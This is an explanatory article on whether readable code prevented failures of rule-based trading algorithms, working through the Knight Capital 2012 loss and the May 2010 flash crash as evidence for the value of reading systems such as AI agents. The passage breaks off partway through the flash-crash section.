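# Did readable code prevent the failures of rule-based trading algorithms?

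## What a rule-based trading algorithm is, and who could read it

A rule-based trading algorithm is a computer program that buys and sells shares, currencies or other financial assets by following instructions that people wrote out in full. The instructions fix when to trade, at what price and how much. Nothing in the program comes from training on data, so every order it sends goes back to a line that a programmer typed. Programs replaced most of the shouting crowds on exchange floors over the 1990s and 2000s, and by 2026 professional trading without any algorithm had become "an exception", according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). (ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, is the EU's markets regulator.)

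Some trading algorithms learn from data. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) reported that most algorithms at brokers and trading firms still followed human-defined instructions, though machine learning was gaining ground. They drew on 189 interviews with market participants from 2017 to 2020. The rule-based share has probably shrunk since.

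Rule-based programs have readable code, meaning that a competent person with access can follow it line by line. Some of them still failed badly, so their history is useful to people who worry about AI agents. These are systems built on a trained model that take actions through tools, such as placing orders. Nobody wrote the inside of a trained model line by line, and interpretability researchers look for ways to find out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Because trading firms had readable programs from the start, their record is some evidence of how much it helps to be able to read a system.

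### Orders, liquidity and the programs that trade

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity of something. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, while a market order is filled at the best price available at that moment. The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in a list called the order book, and a computer, the matching engine, pairs buyers with sellers whenever their prices meet.

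Suppose the book for some share holds offers to sell 200 at $10.01, 400 at $10.02 and 1,000 at $10.05. A market order to buy 1,000 shares takes all of the first two offers and 400 shares of the last. The buyer pays $10.03 a share on average, and the lowest offer rises by four cents, to $10.05. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, and this book has very little of it. Traders can also cancel their limit orders, so liquidity may disappear within a second.

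A pension fund with $100 million to sell has the same problem on a much larger scale, and it gets worse if other traders notice the selling halfway through and adjust their prices. The usual remedy is an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market over time. Traders call the customer's whole order the parent order and the small ones child orders. Beason and Wahal studied four widely used execution algorithms in US shares between 2012 and 2016 in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (2020). The average parent order was for $287,000 and ran for 84 minutes. About 2.3 million parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, or about 130 each.

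The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, works through a simple case in BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020): a trader wants to sell $60 million for yen over 60 minutes. Stripped to its bones, the program is this:

```
1  left = 60                        (millions of dollars still to sell)
2  once a minute, while left > 0:
3      amount = 1
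4      sell amount now, to whoever bids most
5      left = left - amount
```

These five lines are a complete rule-based algorithm. It sells a million dollars a minute for an hour and then stops. A careful reader will also notice that no line refers to the price. If most of the buyers leave and the best bid drops by a tenth, line 4 sells anyway. The reader could add a minimum price, though the order might then never finish. But reading the code won't show what price the seller will get, because that depends on who else has orders in the book.

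Commercial versions are longer. BIS describes programs that vary their timing at random so other traders cannot guess the next sale, and that check their progress against the schedule as often as once a second, selling more aggressively when they fall behind. Some base their schedule on statistical models of how prices respond to selling, which makes them borderline cases of "rule-based" algorithms.

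The other party in many of these trades is a high-frequency trader, a firm whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and react in fractions of a second. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) noted that the term had no precise legal or regulatory definition in the United States. HKIMR's *Algorithmic and High-frequency Trading in Hong Kong's Equity Market* (2021), from a research institute linked to Hong Kong's monetary authority, put such firms' share of US equity turnover at 20% in 2005, 60% in 2009 and around 50% later.

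Many high-frequency traders are market makers. They post a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and profit from the difference. They avoid large holdings, so a firm that buys from the pension fund's algorithm will soon try to sell again. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote in the London Review of Books in 2011 that a person needs about 140 milliseconds to react to a sudden sound, while a message from Chicago took about 16 milliseconds to reach the New York Stock Exchange's computers in New Jersey. Traders found even that too slow, so they rented space for their machines next to the exchange's own.

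### Readable to whom

Whether a trading program is transparent depends on who is trying to read it. Engineers at the firm that wrote it can read the code at any time. A regulator can read it on request, if the law allows such a request. In a few cases anyone can read the rules, because some index providers publish how their indices will change, and programs on public blockchains are open to everyone.

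Nearly all trading code stayed inside the firm. Source code is usually an automated trader's most valuable asset, and *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016), on the law-firm blog Crowell Trade Secrets Trends, calls it a "fiercely protected trade secret". The US futures regulator, the CFTC, needed a subpoena to obtain it. The CFTC planned to remove that requirement but dropped the plan in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). Brokers withhold even their trading data for fear of revealing how their algorithms are designed, according to Beason and Wahal, who could refer to the four algorithms they studied only as A, B, C and D.

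Even inside the firms that use or supply an algorithm, few people may read its code. The pension fund in the example would normally use a broker's algorithm, choosing the duration and perhaps a price limit without seeing the source. At the broker, the readers may be a handful of engineers. ESMA notes that EU rules require a firm's compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how its algorithms operate and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have the detailed technical knowledge. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the compliance staff who check the program may never have read it.

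### The five steps of oversight

Access to the code is where oversight begins. To keep a program from doing harm, or at least to learn from the harm, somebody has to manage five things:

1. Having the text and settings that are actually running. The settings matter as much as the code. The program above is harmless at $1 million a minute, but the same five lines with a 60 in line 3 would put the whole order on the market at once.
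2. Foreseeing what they will do, including in markets unlike the one the programmer had in mind.
3. Noticing trouble in time.
4. Stopping it, usually with a kill switch, a function that cancels a program's open orders and stops it sending more.
5. Explaining it afterwards.

Readable code matters most for foreseeing and explaining problems. A firm can notice a problem and stop its system without it, as an incident that Min and Borch reconstructed shows. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the fast transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital, a London trading firm, used to monitor its system in a data centre near Chicago. The system went on trading normally, but the firm could no longer follow its orders closely. The head of trading switched to a manual monitoring tool, judged it too slow and activated the kill switch. Tyler's strategies came from machine learning, so there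 were no hand-written trading rules to consult, but an automatic alert and the kill switch were enough to notice the problem and stop the system. The response took almost half an hour, which is a long time in a market where programs react in microseconds.

For any failure, we therefore need to establish the step at which oversight broke down. Better code would have been irrelevant if nobody was watching or nobody could find the off switch. A failure that occurred even though engineers had read the program, because they misjudged what it would do, is much more direct evidence against the value of reading code.

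A failure that a firm averts ordinarily leaves no public trace. Outsiders know about the severed cables only because Tyler Capital opened its confidential incident reports to two researchers. When an engineer reads a proposed change, sees that it would sell without limit and fixes it, no regulator investigates. If reading caught ninety-nine of every hundred dangerous faults, the public record would contain only the hundredth. Cases of failure can therefore show that readable code was not sufficient, and often where it fell short, but they cannot show that it was useless. They also do not show how often reading works, since nobody has counted the programs that engineers read, corrected and then ran for years without incident.

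### Accidents without a faulty part

Even a perfect reader of the code may be unable to prevent some failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general version of this idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that certain systems will occasionally have accidents even when each part is well made and nobody blunders. He named two conditions that together produce such accidents.

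One condition is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that the people in charge cannot see or cannot understand at the time. The other is tight coupling, in which the output of one part feeds straight into the next with so little slack that nobody has time to step in. MacKenzie writes in the London Review of Books that complexity means it takes time to work out what has gone wrong, and tight coupling means that time is not available. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that an assembly line is safe from this sort of accident because a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effects elsewhere. A university is complex, but its problems can usually wait, whereas a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

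Trading code can meet them too, as a small change to the five-line program shows. Suppose line 3 sets the amount to 10% of what the whole market traded in the previous minute. This is a percent-of-volume algorithm, a standard commercial type designed to sell more when the market is busy and can absorb more. If everyone else trades $100 million a minute, the program first sells $10 million, which brings the market's total to $110 million. It then sells $11 million, and the total soon settles at about $111 million.

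BIS asks what might happen if fifteen such programs ran at once. In the first minute they sell 10 each, 150 between them, and total volume comes to 250. Each program now sells 25, and the total reaches 475. A minute later it is over 800. In general, if *n* programs each sell a share *p* of the last minute's volume *V*, and everyone else trades *X*, then

*V*(next minute) = *X* + *n* × *p* × *V*(this minute)

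When *n* × *p* is below 1, the volume settles at *X* / (1 − *n* × *p*). When it is 1 or more, volume grows until the parent orders are complete or the buyers give up. With fifteen programs at 10%, *n* × *p* is 1.5. This calculation is crude, since it assumes that buyers absorb every sale and that nobody has capped the pace. But an engineer who read any one of the fifteen programs would find no error, because each program is correct on its own. At a given *p*, whether volume settles or keeps growing depends on *n*, which appears nowhere in the code.

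Min and Borch argue that automated markets as a whole fit Perrow's description. US shares trade on thirteen exchanges and more than forty other venues, and programs at competing firms monitor the same order books and respond to one another far faster than a person could intervene. These interactions are often unpredictable even when the individual programs are predictable.

Scholars of what they call high-reliability organisations dispute the theory. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for years with very few accidents, and they credit good management. Min and Borch think trading firms can learn a good deal from such organisations, but warn that precautions which are prudent for one firm can do harm when every firm takes them. A stop-loss order, for example, protects its owner by selling automatically once the price falls to a set level, but the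 sale also pushes the price down towards the next firm's stop-loss. MacKenzie sympathised with Perrow but conceded that nobody had tested the theory very systematically.

It also does not cover every fast disaster. Perrow himself did not count the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident, and blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers. Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, had left old code on one server, which counts as a faulty part. The flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes without news that would explain the size of the move, fits much better because it came largely from simple programs acting on one another. Someone reading the right file might have caught Knight's fault, but it is less clear that any single program in the flash crash contained a fault to catch.

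## Knight Capital, 2012: old code left on one server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. On the morning of Wednesday, 1 August 2012, its systems turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. When the trading stopped about 45 minutes later, Knight held roughly $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies without owning them, and would have to buy them back. Knight first put the loss at $440 million. By October the figure was $461.1 million, as Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, eleven months after the accident.

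Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. The order settled the SEC's case against Knight, which paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC wrote it to show which rules Knight had broken, but it also traces how the code went wrong over nine years, in enough detail to follow the fault from one change to the next.

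The faulty program was SMARS, a rule-based order router whose code Knight's engineers could read. It received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges. About 1% or more of US share trading went through it.

### A loop loses its counter, 2003 to 2005

Traders who made markets by hand used a SMARS function called Power Peg to keep an order open at a fixed price, and SMARS renewed the order each time somebody traded against it. This description comes from *The Knight Capital Disaster* (2023), a Speculative Branches blog post by Nima Badizadegan, a computer systems engineer, who drew on public sources and accounts from people who worked at Knight. Badizadegan calls the account second- or third-hand, and it conflicts with the SEC's in places. For example, Badizadegan gives the number of servers as ten, while the SEC counted eight. Details that come only from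 the post are less certain than the rest.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. The code stayed in SMARS, where an incoming order could still set it off.

Power Peg had a counter that added up the shares already traded for a parent order and stopped the program from sending more child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code because it wanted to use it for another application. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change.

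Knight's source code is not public, so what follows is a simplified reconstruction from the SEC's description. Before the move, the loop worked roughly like this:

```
1  filled = 0
2  while filled < size of parent order:
3      send a child order
4      filled = shares traded so far for this parent order
```

After the move, the counting line ran before the loop started:

```
1  filled = shares traded so far for this parent order
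2  while filled < size of parent order:
3      send a child order
```

Suppose a customer wants to buy 100 shares, each child order is for 50, and every child order finds a seller.

| Child orders sent | Shares bought | *filled*, counter inside the loop | *filled*, counter moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100, so the loop ends | 0 |
| 3 | 150 | no third order | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | no further orders | 0 |

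In the second version, the program counts once, before it has traded anything, and gets zero. After every child order it compares that zero with 100 and sends another order. The first two child orders give the customer the 100 shares, and Knight itself ends up owning the shares from all the later ones. On 1 August the average parent order led to about 19,000 trades of about 100 shares each, or 1.9 million shares, and cost Knight more than $2 million. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it could not pass this on to SMARS.

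Someone reading the code in 2003 would have found nothing wrong, because Power Peg still worked. At most, they could have suggested deleting the function because nobody used it. According to Badizadegan, deleting it would have been a nuisance, since its code was tangled up with other code in the server.

The best time to catch the fault by reading the code was 2005, when the mistake was new. In the reconstruction above, it takes about a minute to find. But the engineer who moved the counter was presumably thinking about the application that needed it. Each line was still correct on its own, so to see the danger, the engineer had to look up every other function that relied on the counter, including one that Knight had retired two years before, and then work out the order in which the calls would now run.

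The SEC wrote that a rule requiring a test could have exposed the fault. Badizadegan gives a slightly different account, in which the 2005 change broke the function that reported Power Peg's trades back to Knight's trading programs. Tests for Power Peg then began to fail, and engineers deleted them because nobody used Power Peg any more. If this account is right, Knight's engineers saw a sign of the fault in 2005 but had a fairly good reason to ignore it.

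### New code behind an old flag

On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a new system for orders from individual investors. It was due to launch on 1 August, so firms that wanted to take part had four weeks between approval and opening day. According to Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012), the exchange had already changed its trading rules 35 times that year, after 73 changes in 2011. Most of the changes were minor, but firms had to keep updating their systems to comply, so anyone who had read a router's code carefully in January would have had new code to read by the summer.

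Knight's new code for SMARS needed a flag, a yes-or-no field in a message, to tell SMARS how to treat an order. Knight's engineers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Badizadegan explains that Knight had kept its message format as small as possible for speed, and the format had no room for another flag.

Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code in the same update, so that a "yes" in the flag would start only the new retail code. But on any server that missed the update, "yes" would still start Power Peg.

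According to Badizadegan, the new code was reviewed and passed automated tests. The reviewers seem to have judged it correctly, since the SEC found that the servers that received it handled their orders properly on 1 August. The danger was in the changeover. To foresee it, a reviewer had to ask how a server still running the old program would handle the same message, and the answer was in a file that the update was supposed to replace.

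Still, from the code alone, a careful reviewer could have objected to the design and proposed an alternative, without knowing that any server would miss the update. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) suggests that Knight might have added a new kind of message instead. An out-of-date server would have crashed when it received that message, a supervising program would have restarted it, and the updated servers would have kept working. This assumes that old software rejects messages it does not recognise, which not all software does, but it is still a good suggestion.

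Large systems still contain old flags. In *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chandratre and Datar (2026) counted 1,659 stale flags among more than 56,000 at DoorDash, the US delivery company, where engineers create about 2,300 new flags a month. They built AI agents to remove stale flags. The agents had to look up the live settings first, because the default value in the source code can differ from the value in production, and a tool that checked only the source could make the wrong behaviour permanent. Engineers accepted the agents' work for 45 of the 50 flags in the evaluation. For the other five, the agents removed most of the dead code but missed one or two links in a chain of calls across several files. At Knight, too, the problem was a chain of calls and a difference between the source code and the running system.

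### Seven servers out of eight

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time over successive days. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the code to one of them. No second technician checked the work. The SMARS group had no written procedures for installing software, though other groups at Knight did.

According to Badizadegan, the operations team had written a script to copy the program to every server so that they would not miss one. When the script could not connect to a server, it skipped it and still reported success. One server was down for maintenance that day and came back with the old version. Knight then tested the new orders on a live server before the launch, but happened to pick one with the new code, so the test did not reveal the problem. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) also describes a script that failed silently, but the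 SEC's findings mention only the technician, so this part of the story is uncertain.

Knight was now running two versions of SMARS but believed it was running only one. An engineer who spent the last days of July studying the new version could have understood it perfectly and still been wrong about what Knight's computers would do on Wednesday morning. Oversight had failed at the first of the five steps, which is having the text and settings that are actually running.

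Knight needed to know which server had the old code. The simplest way to find out was to compare the files on the servers, which required no programming skill and no understanding of trading or of SMARS. Engineers routinely compare files by their checksums, short numbers computed from a file's contents that change when the contents change. Seven servers would have had matching checksums and one a different checksum, which would have identified it in seconds. The SEC thought that even "a simple double-check" could have caught the missed server.

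More powerful methods of analysis have the same limitation. *Software is infrastructure* uses Knight as one of its examples to argue for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Even a flawless proof about the new version of SMARS would have applied only to the seven servers that ran it. Preventing the accident would also have required a proof about the installation, or about how the old and new versions behave side by side. An attempt in 2005 to prove that Power Peg always stops when the parent order is full would have failed and exposed the moved counter, but Knight had little reason to pay for proofs about a function it had abandoned.

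Knight had lost money through a similar mismatch before. In October 2011 it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery arrangements, using test data. On Monday morning one of its market-making desks mistakenly continued to use the test data and generated live price quotes from it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC reported no fault in the quoting program itself, so a person who read its code would probably have approved it. To find the mistake, they would have needed to check the data the program was using. Afterwards Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting once somebody had traded with it, and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised these repairs as too narrow because they guarded against the same accident but left the firm's other systems unchanged.

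Two costly mismatches within ten months suggest that Knight did not keep good track of what its machines were running. It is less clear how unusual this was. Badizadegan writes that other trading firms reviewed their practices after Knight's accident, and that some quietly admitted that theirs had been similar and that they had been lucky.

### Ninety-seven e-mails and a repair

Knight had some warning of the problem on the eighth server. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, as SMARS processed retail orders intended for trading before the market opened, an internal system sent automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally look at them when they came in.

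To recognise the problem, anyone who opened one of the emails would have needed to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight stopped using it, and to realise that an up-to-date server should not have produced a message about it. A new employee might not have understood the phrase "Power Peg disabled", and a veteran could have found it reassuring, since Power Peg was supposed to be disabled.

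When the market opened at 9:30, the 212 orders began to reach Power Peg, and the trouble became obvious to people who had never seen Knight's code. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, a newspaper report by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced from the following days, reconstructed the morning from trading volumes. Volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58 at about six times the average and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. The exchange's chief executive said that his staff had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. In 37 companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the share price moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, went above $14.

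Knight's managers could see that something was wrong, but not what. The firm's systems put trades that they could not match to a customer's order into a holding account, the 33 Account, and senior staff watched a huge position build up there from the opening. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight's monitoring screen did not display it, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could tell little from its contents about where the new trades were coming from. The limit also could not block orders, although the SEC's Market Access Rule already required brokers to have automatic limits that could. SMARS had a price check, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had.

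Knight therefore noticed the problem quickly but was slow to stop it. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that the delay baffled them, because an automated trading firm normally has a kill switch. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its managers relied on the technology team to find and repair the fault while SMARS kept trading.

The technology team had the source code, but there was a lot of it to search, and Knight lost about $10 million for each minute they spent looking. Staff went through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to two people briefed on the matter who spoke to Bloomberg (*Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*, Gulf News). Badizadegan adds that Knight first suspected new and experimental trading programs and switched them off while the retail orders kept coming.

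After the engineers narrowed the problem down to SMARS, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it and restored the previous version. Engineers normally do this when a system misbehaves shortly after an update, but here it made the problem worse. The previous version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so Power Peg now ran on eight servers instead of one. We don't know how much of the loss came from this change, because the SEC didn't publish when it was made or how many orders arrived afterward.

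To avoid the mistake, an engineer had to connect facts scattered over nine years: one server still had the old program, the retail flag had previously belonged to Power Peg, and Power Peg no longer stopped when it should. All three facts were available inside the firm. It was also natural to blame the new software, and that belief lasted beyond the morning. Two days later, Cendrowski (2012), in *Why Knight won't be the only one*, reported that Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, had said on television that the company's new software had sent out the erroneous trades.

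Within a couple of weeks, news reports summarised in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* correctly blamed an old, dormant program that Knight had reactivated by accident. The SEC later traced the fault to the relocation of one function seven years before the accident. Investigators can seldom be so exact about a failure, and it is hard to see how they could have been if nobody could read the program. Readable code helped most clearly in explaining the accident afterwards. During the accident, the engineers could have switched SMARS off without knowing the cause, but they left it running while they searched for one.

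### Allspaw's objection

John Allspaw, an engineer in web operations, argues in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* that engineers should not treat the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. He goes through the order almost paragraph by paragraph, and thinks it is a mistake to search its findings for moments when somebody should have known better.

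Allspaw argues that the SEC's order competently does a regulator's job, which is to compare what a firm did with what the rules required. The order makes many statements about what Knight did not have, did not check and did not consider. Allspaw calls these counterfactuals because they describe events that never took place. They cannot explain why people acted as they did, since people do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals and what they can see. A proper investigation would have to reconstruct that point of view by talking to the staff who did the work, whose accounts are missing from the order.

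Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Allspaw asks whether Knight's precautions would look as careless if the same chain of events had cost $1,000. He also asks whether the finding about the 97 e-mails would read differently if there had been one, or 10,000, and whether the system had sent such messages before on days when nothing was wrong. Engineers everywhere receive automatic warnings that they have learned to ignore, usually for good reasons. Allspaw also points out that the disastrous repair, restoring the last working version, was an ordinary response to trouble after an update.

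Allspaw is also sceptical about the review that Knight omitted. In 1992, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson chaired a committee to review the Space Shuttle's software. NASA was spending $100 million a year on maintaining it, and there were still gaps that caused concern. The post ends with questions that the SEC left open. What made the technician confident that all the servers had the new code? Was there any sign that the eighth was different? Which signals suggested that going back to the old version would help?

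Badizadegan later offered answers to some of these questions, writing that the technician was confident because the script reported success, and that the engineers went back to the old version because they believed it was good. Both answers support Allspaw's view that the staff behaved more sensibly than the order suggests. But they are second-hand at best, and Badizadegan also knew the outcome.

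Two readers objected in the comments under Allspaw's post. One, JC, thought hindsight was irrelevant. The SEC had told brokers in 2010 to put automatic checks between their systems and the market, long before anyone outside Knight had heard of Power Peg, and Knight's router did not have them. Allspaw replied that the rule only requires "appropriate" limits and that ten firms would give ten answers about what is appropriate. Firms would differ on the exact number, but JC's argument is stronger because Knight's $2 million limit could not block an order. The other reader, Richard Cook, who studies how complex systems fail, objected that the neutral investigation Allspaw wants may be impossible, because in laboratory studies people who know an outcome judge earlier decisions in its light even after being warned about the bias. Interviews with Knight's staff would have had the same problem, though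 they could still have established what was on people's screens.

The criticism does not affect the basic facts about the code. One server still had the old program, the counter had moved, and the flag had changed its meaning, regardless of how much money Knight lost. No court tested these findings, because Knight settled. But Allspaw does not dispute them, and Badizadegan's version, though it differs in other ways, also includes the reused flag and the missed server.

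The SEC's suggestions about what might have prevented the accident are less convincing. Someone would have compared the eight servers only with a reason to doubt that they matched, and a script that reported success would have removed that reason. Whether the e-mails gave Knight a realistic chance to catch the problem depends on how many false alarms the same people had already received. A retest in 2005 would have helped only if somebody had cared about the result. The necessary information existed inside Knight at each of these dates, but this does not show that a competent engineer would have found it.

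Knight is therefore poor evidence that engineers misjudge code they have read. None of these accounts describes anyone reading the program on the eighth server and wrongly judging it safe. The closest case is the repair, when the engineers trusted the old version of SMARS because it had worked for years. It had worked only as long as no order arrived with the flag set to "yes".

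## The 2010 flash crash: simple programs acting on one another

Investigators traced Knight's loss to old code that one server should not have been running. Nobody has found a comparable fault behind the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 1,000 points in under five minutes and recovered nearly all of it in the next fifteen. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their preliminary findings of 18 May and final findings of 30 September. The final report remains the official account, but people began disputing it within weeks.

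The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A seller gains if the index falls, so a fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to insure against a drop. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), but investors can make much the same investment on the stock exchanges by buying SPY, a fund that tracks the index. The two prices normally move together because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

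### A large order on a bad day

Share prices had been falling since the morning, partly because investors feared Greece would default. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow was down about 2.5%. The buy orders in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion, according to a trade-press summary of the official report, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

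At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but journalists identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a percent-of-volume algorithm, which the regulators said was set to target sales of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Nothing in the official account suggests that the program did anything other than follow this rule.

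An engineer who read this rule on the morning of 6 May would have seen at once that it had no price limit, but might not have objected. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that an average of 2.4 million E-minis traded per day over the three previous days, or about 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that volume, roughly 530 a minute, the order would have taken two hours and twenty minutes, longer than the time left before the close. The order was also less than 4% of a typical day's volume. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) reports that fund managers often consider orders of up to 5% or 10% of daily volume prudent.

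The program finished in about 19 minutes. Two orders of similar size in the previous year had taken five and six hours. One of them came from the same company, which had executed it partly by hand.

For the first nine minutes, high-frequency traders, arbitrageurs and longer-term investors bought what the program sold. The high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the program for the same buyers. The E-mini fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold SPY or individual shares, which pushed down prices on the stock exchanges too.

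The worst 15 seconds came just before 2:45:28, when the E-mini lost another 1.7% and the waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's total. Then the CME's computer stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Soon after trading resumed, the price began to rise, and it gained about 5% over the next ten minutes. The program kept selling during the recovery until 2:51.

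A separate crisis in individual shares began after 2:45. Many firms' systems had paused automatically, and their staff had to decide whether the prices on their screens were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about. As firms withdrew, the only buy orders left for some shares were placeholders at a cent, which market makers had posted because they had to quote a price at all times. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them. Many came from small investors' orders, including stop-loss orders.

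### How volume fed on itself

Percent-of-volume programs can drive one another's sales upwards without limit, as the BIS example of fifteen such programs showed, but a single program set to 9%, acting alone, adds about a tenth to the market's volume and then settles at a steady pace. On 6 May, however, the high-frequency traders who bought from the program soon sold again, often to one another, and every resale counted as volume.

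Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times within a minute, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. If everyone else trades *X* contracts a minute, then

*V*(next minute) = *X* + 0.09 × *h* × *V*(this minute)

As in the BIS example, volume keeps growing if the multiplier, here 0.09 × *h*, is above 1, which happens once *h* passes 11. With an invented *X* of 20,000, and 20,000 contracts traded in the minute before it starts, the program sells these numbers of contracts:

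| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,962 | 1,977 | 1,978 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 2,772 | 3,297 | 3,580 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 3,744 | 5,844 | 8,111 |

The program is the same in every row. A careful reader might notice that it uses volume as a proxy for liquidity and wonder what would happen if the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Answering that requires *h*, which depends on other firms' programs.

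The real program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute, five times the pace that the previous days' volume implied. Resale was most extreme between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. Because the program's quota was nine per cent of volume, those 14 seconds raised it by about 2,400 contracts, even though the trading found almost no lasting buyers.

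The true figure may be half that, because the regulators' totals seem to count the buyer's and the seller's side of each trade separately. If the totals counted each trade only once, the volume given for 2:41 to 2:44 would have led the program to sell about 38,000 contracts, more than it sold in all 13 minutes.

Kyle, one of the economists who worked on the CFTC's data, described the same loop in slides titled *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. The hot potato trading made the 9% program sell faster, and the faster selling probably pushed the price down further for a while. This effect is only probable because the program sold its other 40,000 contracts in the six minutes or so after the pause, at nearly 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising. Fast selling did the most damage when few buyers were left, and the program's rule could not distinguish those minutes from the others.

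### Five seconds without trading

The pause at 2:45:28 came from Stop Logic, a CME safeguard meant to prevent chain reactions of stop-loss orders. If such a chain would move the E-mini more than six index points, about half a per cent, the matching engine stops trading for five seconds. During that time traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but none are filled. An auction then sets a new starting price.

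The pause briefly broke the loop because nobody could pass a contract on, and it gave buyers time to return. It required no information about the programs involved. The regulators concluded that it had worked.

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) are less sure. They examined the E-mini's order book millisecond by millisecond and found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed. The usual link between futures in Chicago and SPY on the Nasdaq exchange then disappeared until about 2:55.

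Aldrich and colleagues also found a different possible cause of the turning point. Some trades in SPY take place away from the exchanges, and in 2010 dealers had 90 seconds to report them. From 2:42:45, some reports arrived later and later with no label to show they were old, so a program could have mistaken a stale price for a current one. The market turned at about the time these reports paused and then, once they were 90 seconds late, began to carry a label. If programs did withdraw because of the stale prices, their code may have been sound, like that of the Knight program that quoted prices from test data. But the frantic trading may equally have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues call their hypothesis tenuous.

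### High-frequency traders kept to their habits

Many people suspected after the crash that high-frequency traders had done something unusual. Kirilenko and colleagues checked this using the E-mini trading records for 3 to 6 May. The CME gives these records to the CFTC, and they show which account bought and which sold in every trade. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days.

From these they picked out the intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a large holding. An account qualified if its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of what it had traded, and if it stayed close to that position from minute to minute. They labelled the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200, market makers. They sorted the accounts using only their trading on 3 to 5 May, so an account stayed in its group even if it traded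 erratically on 6 May.

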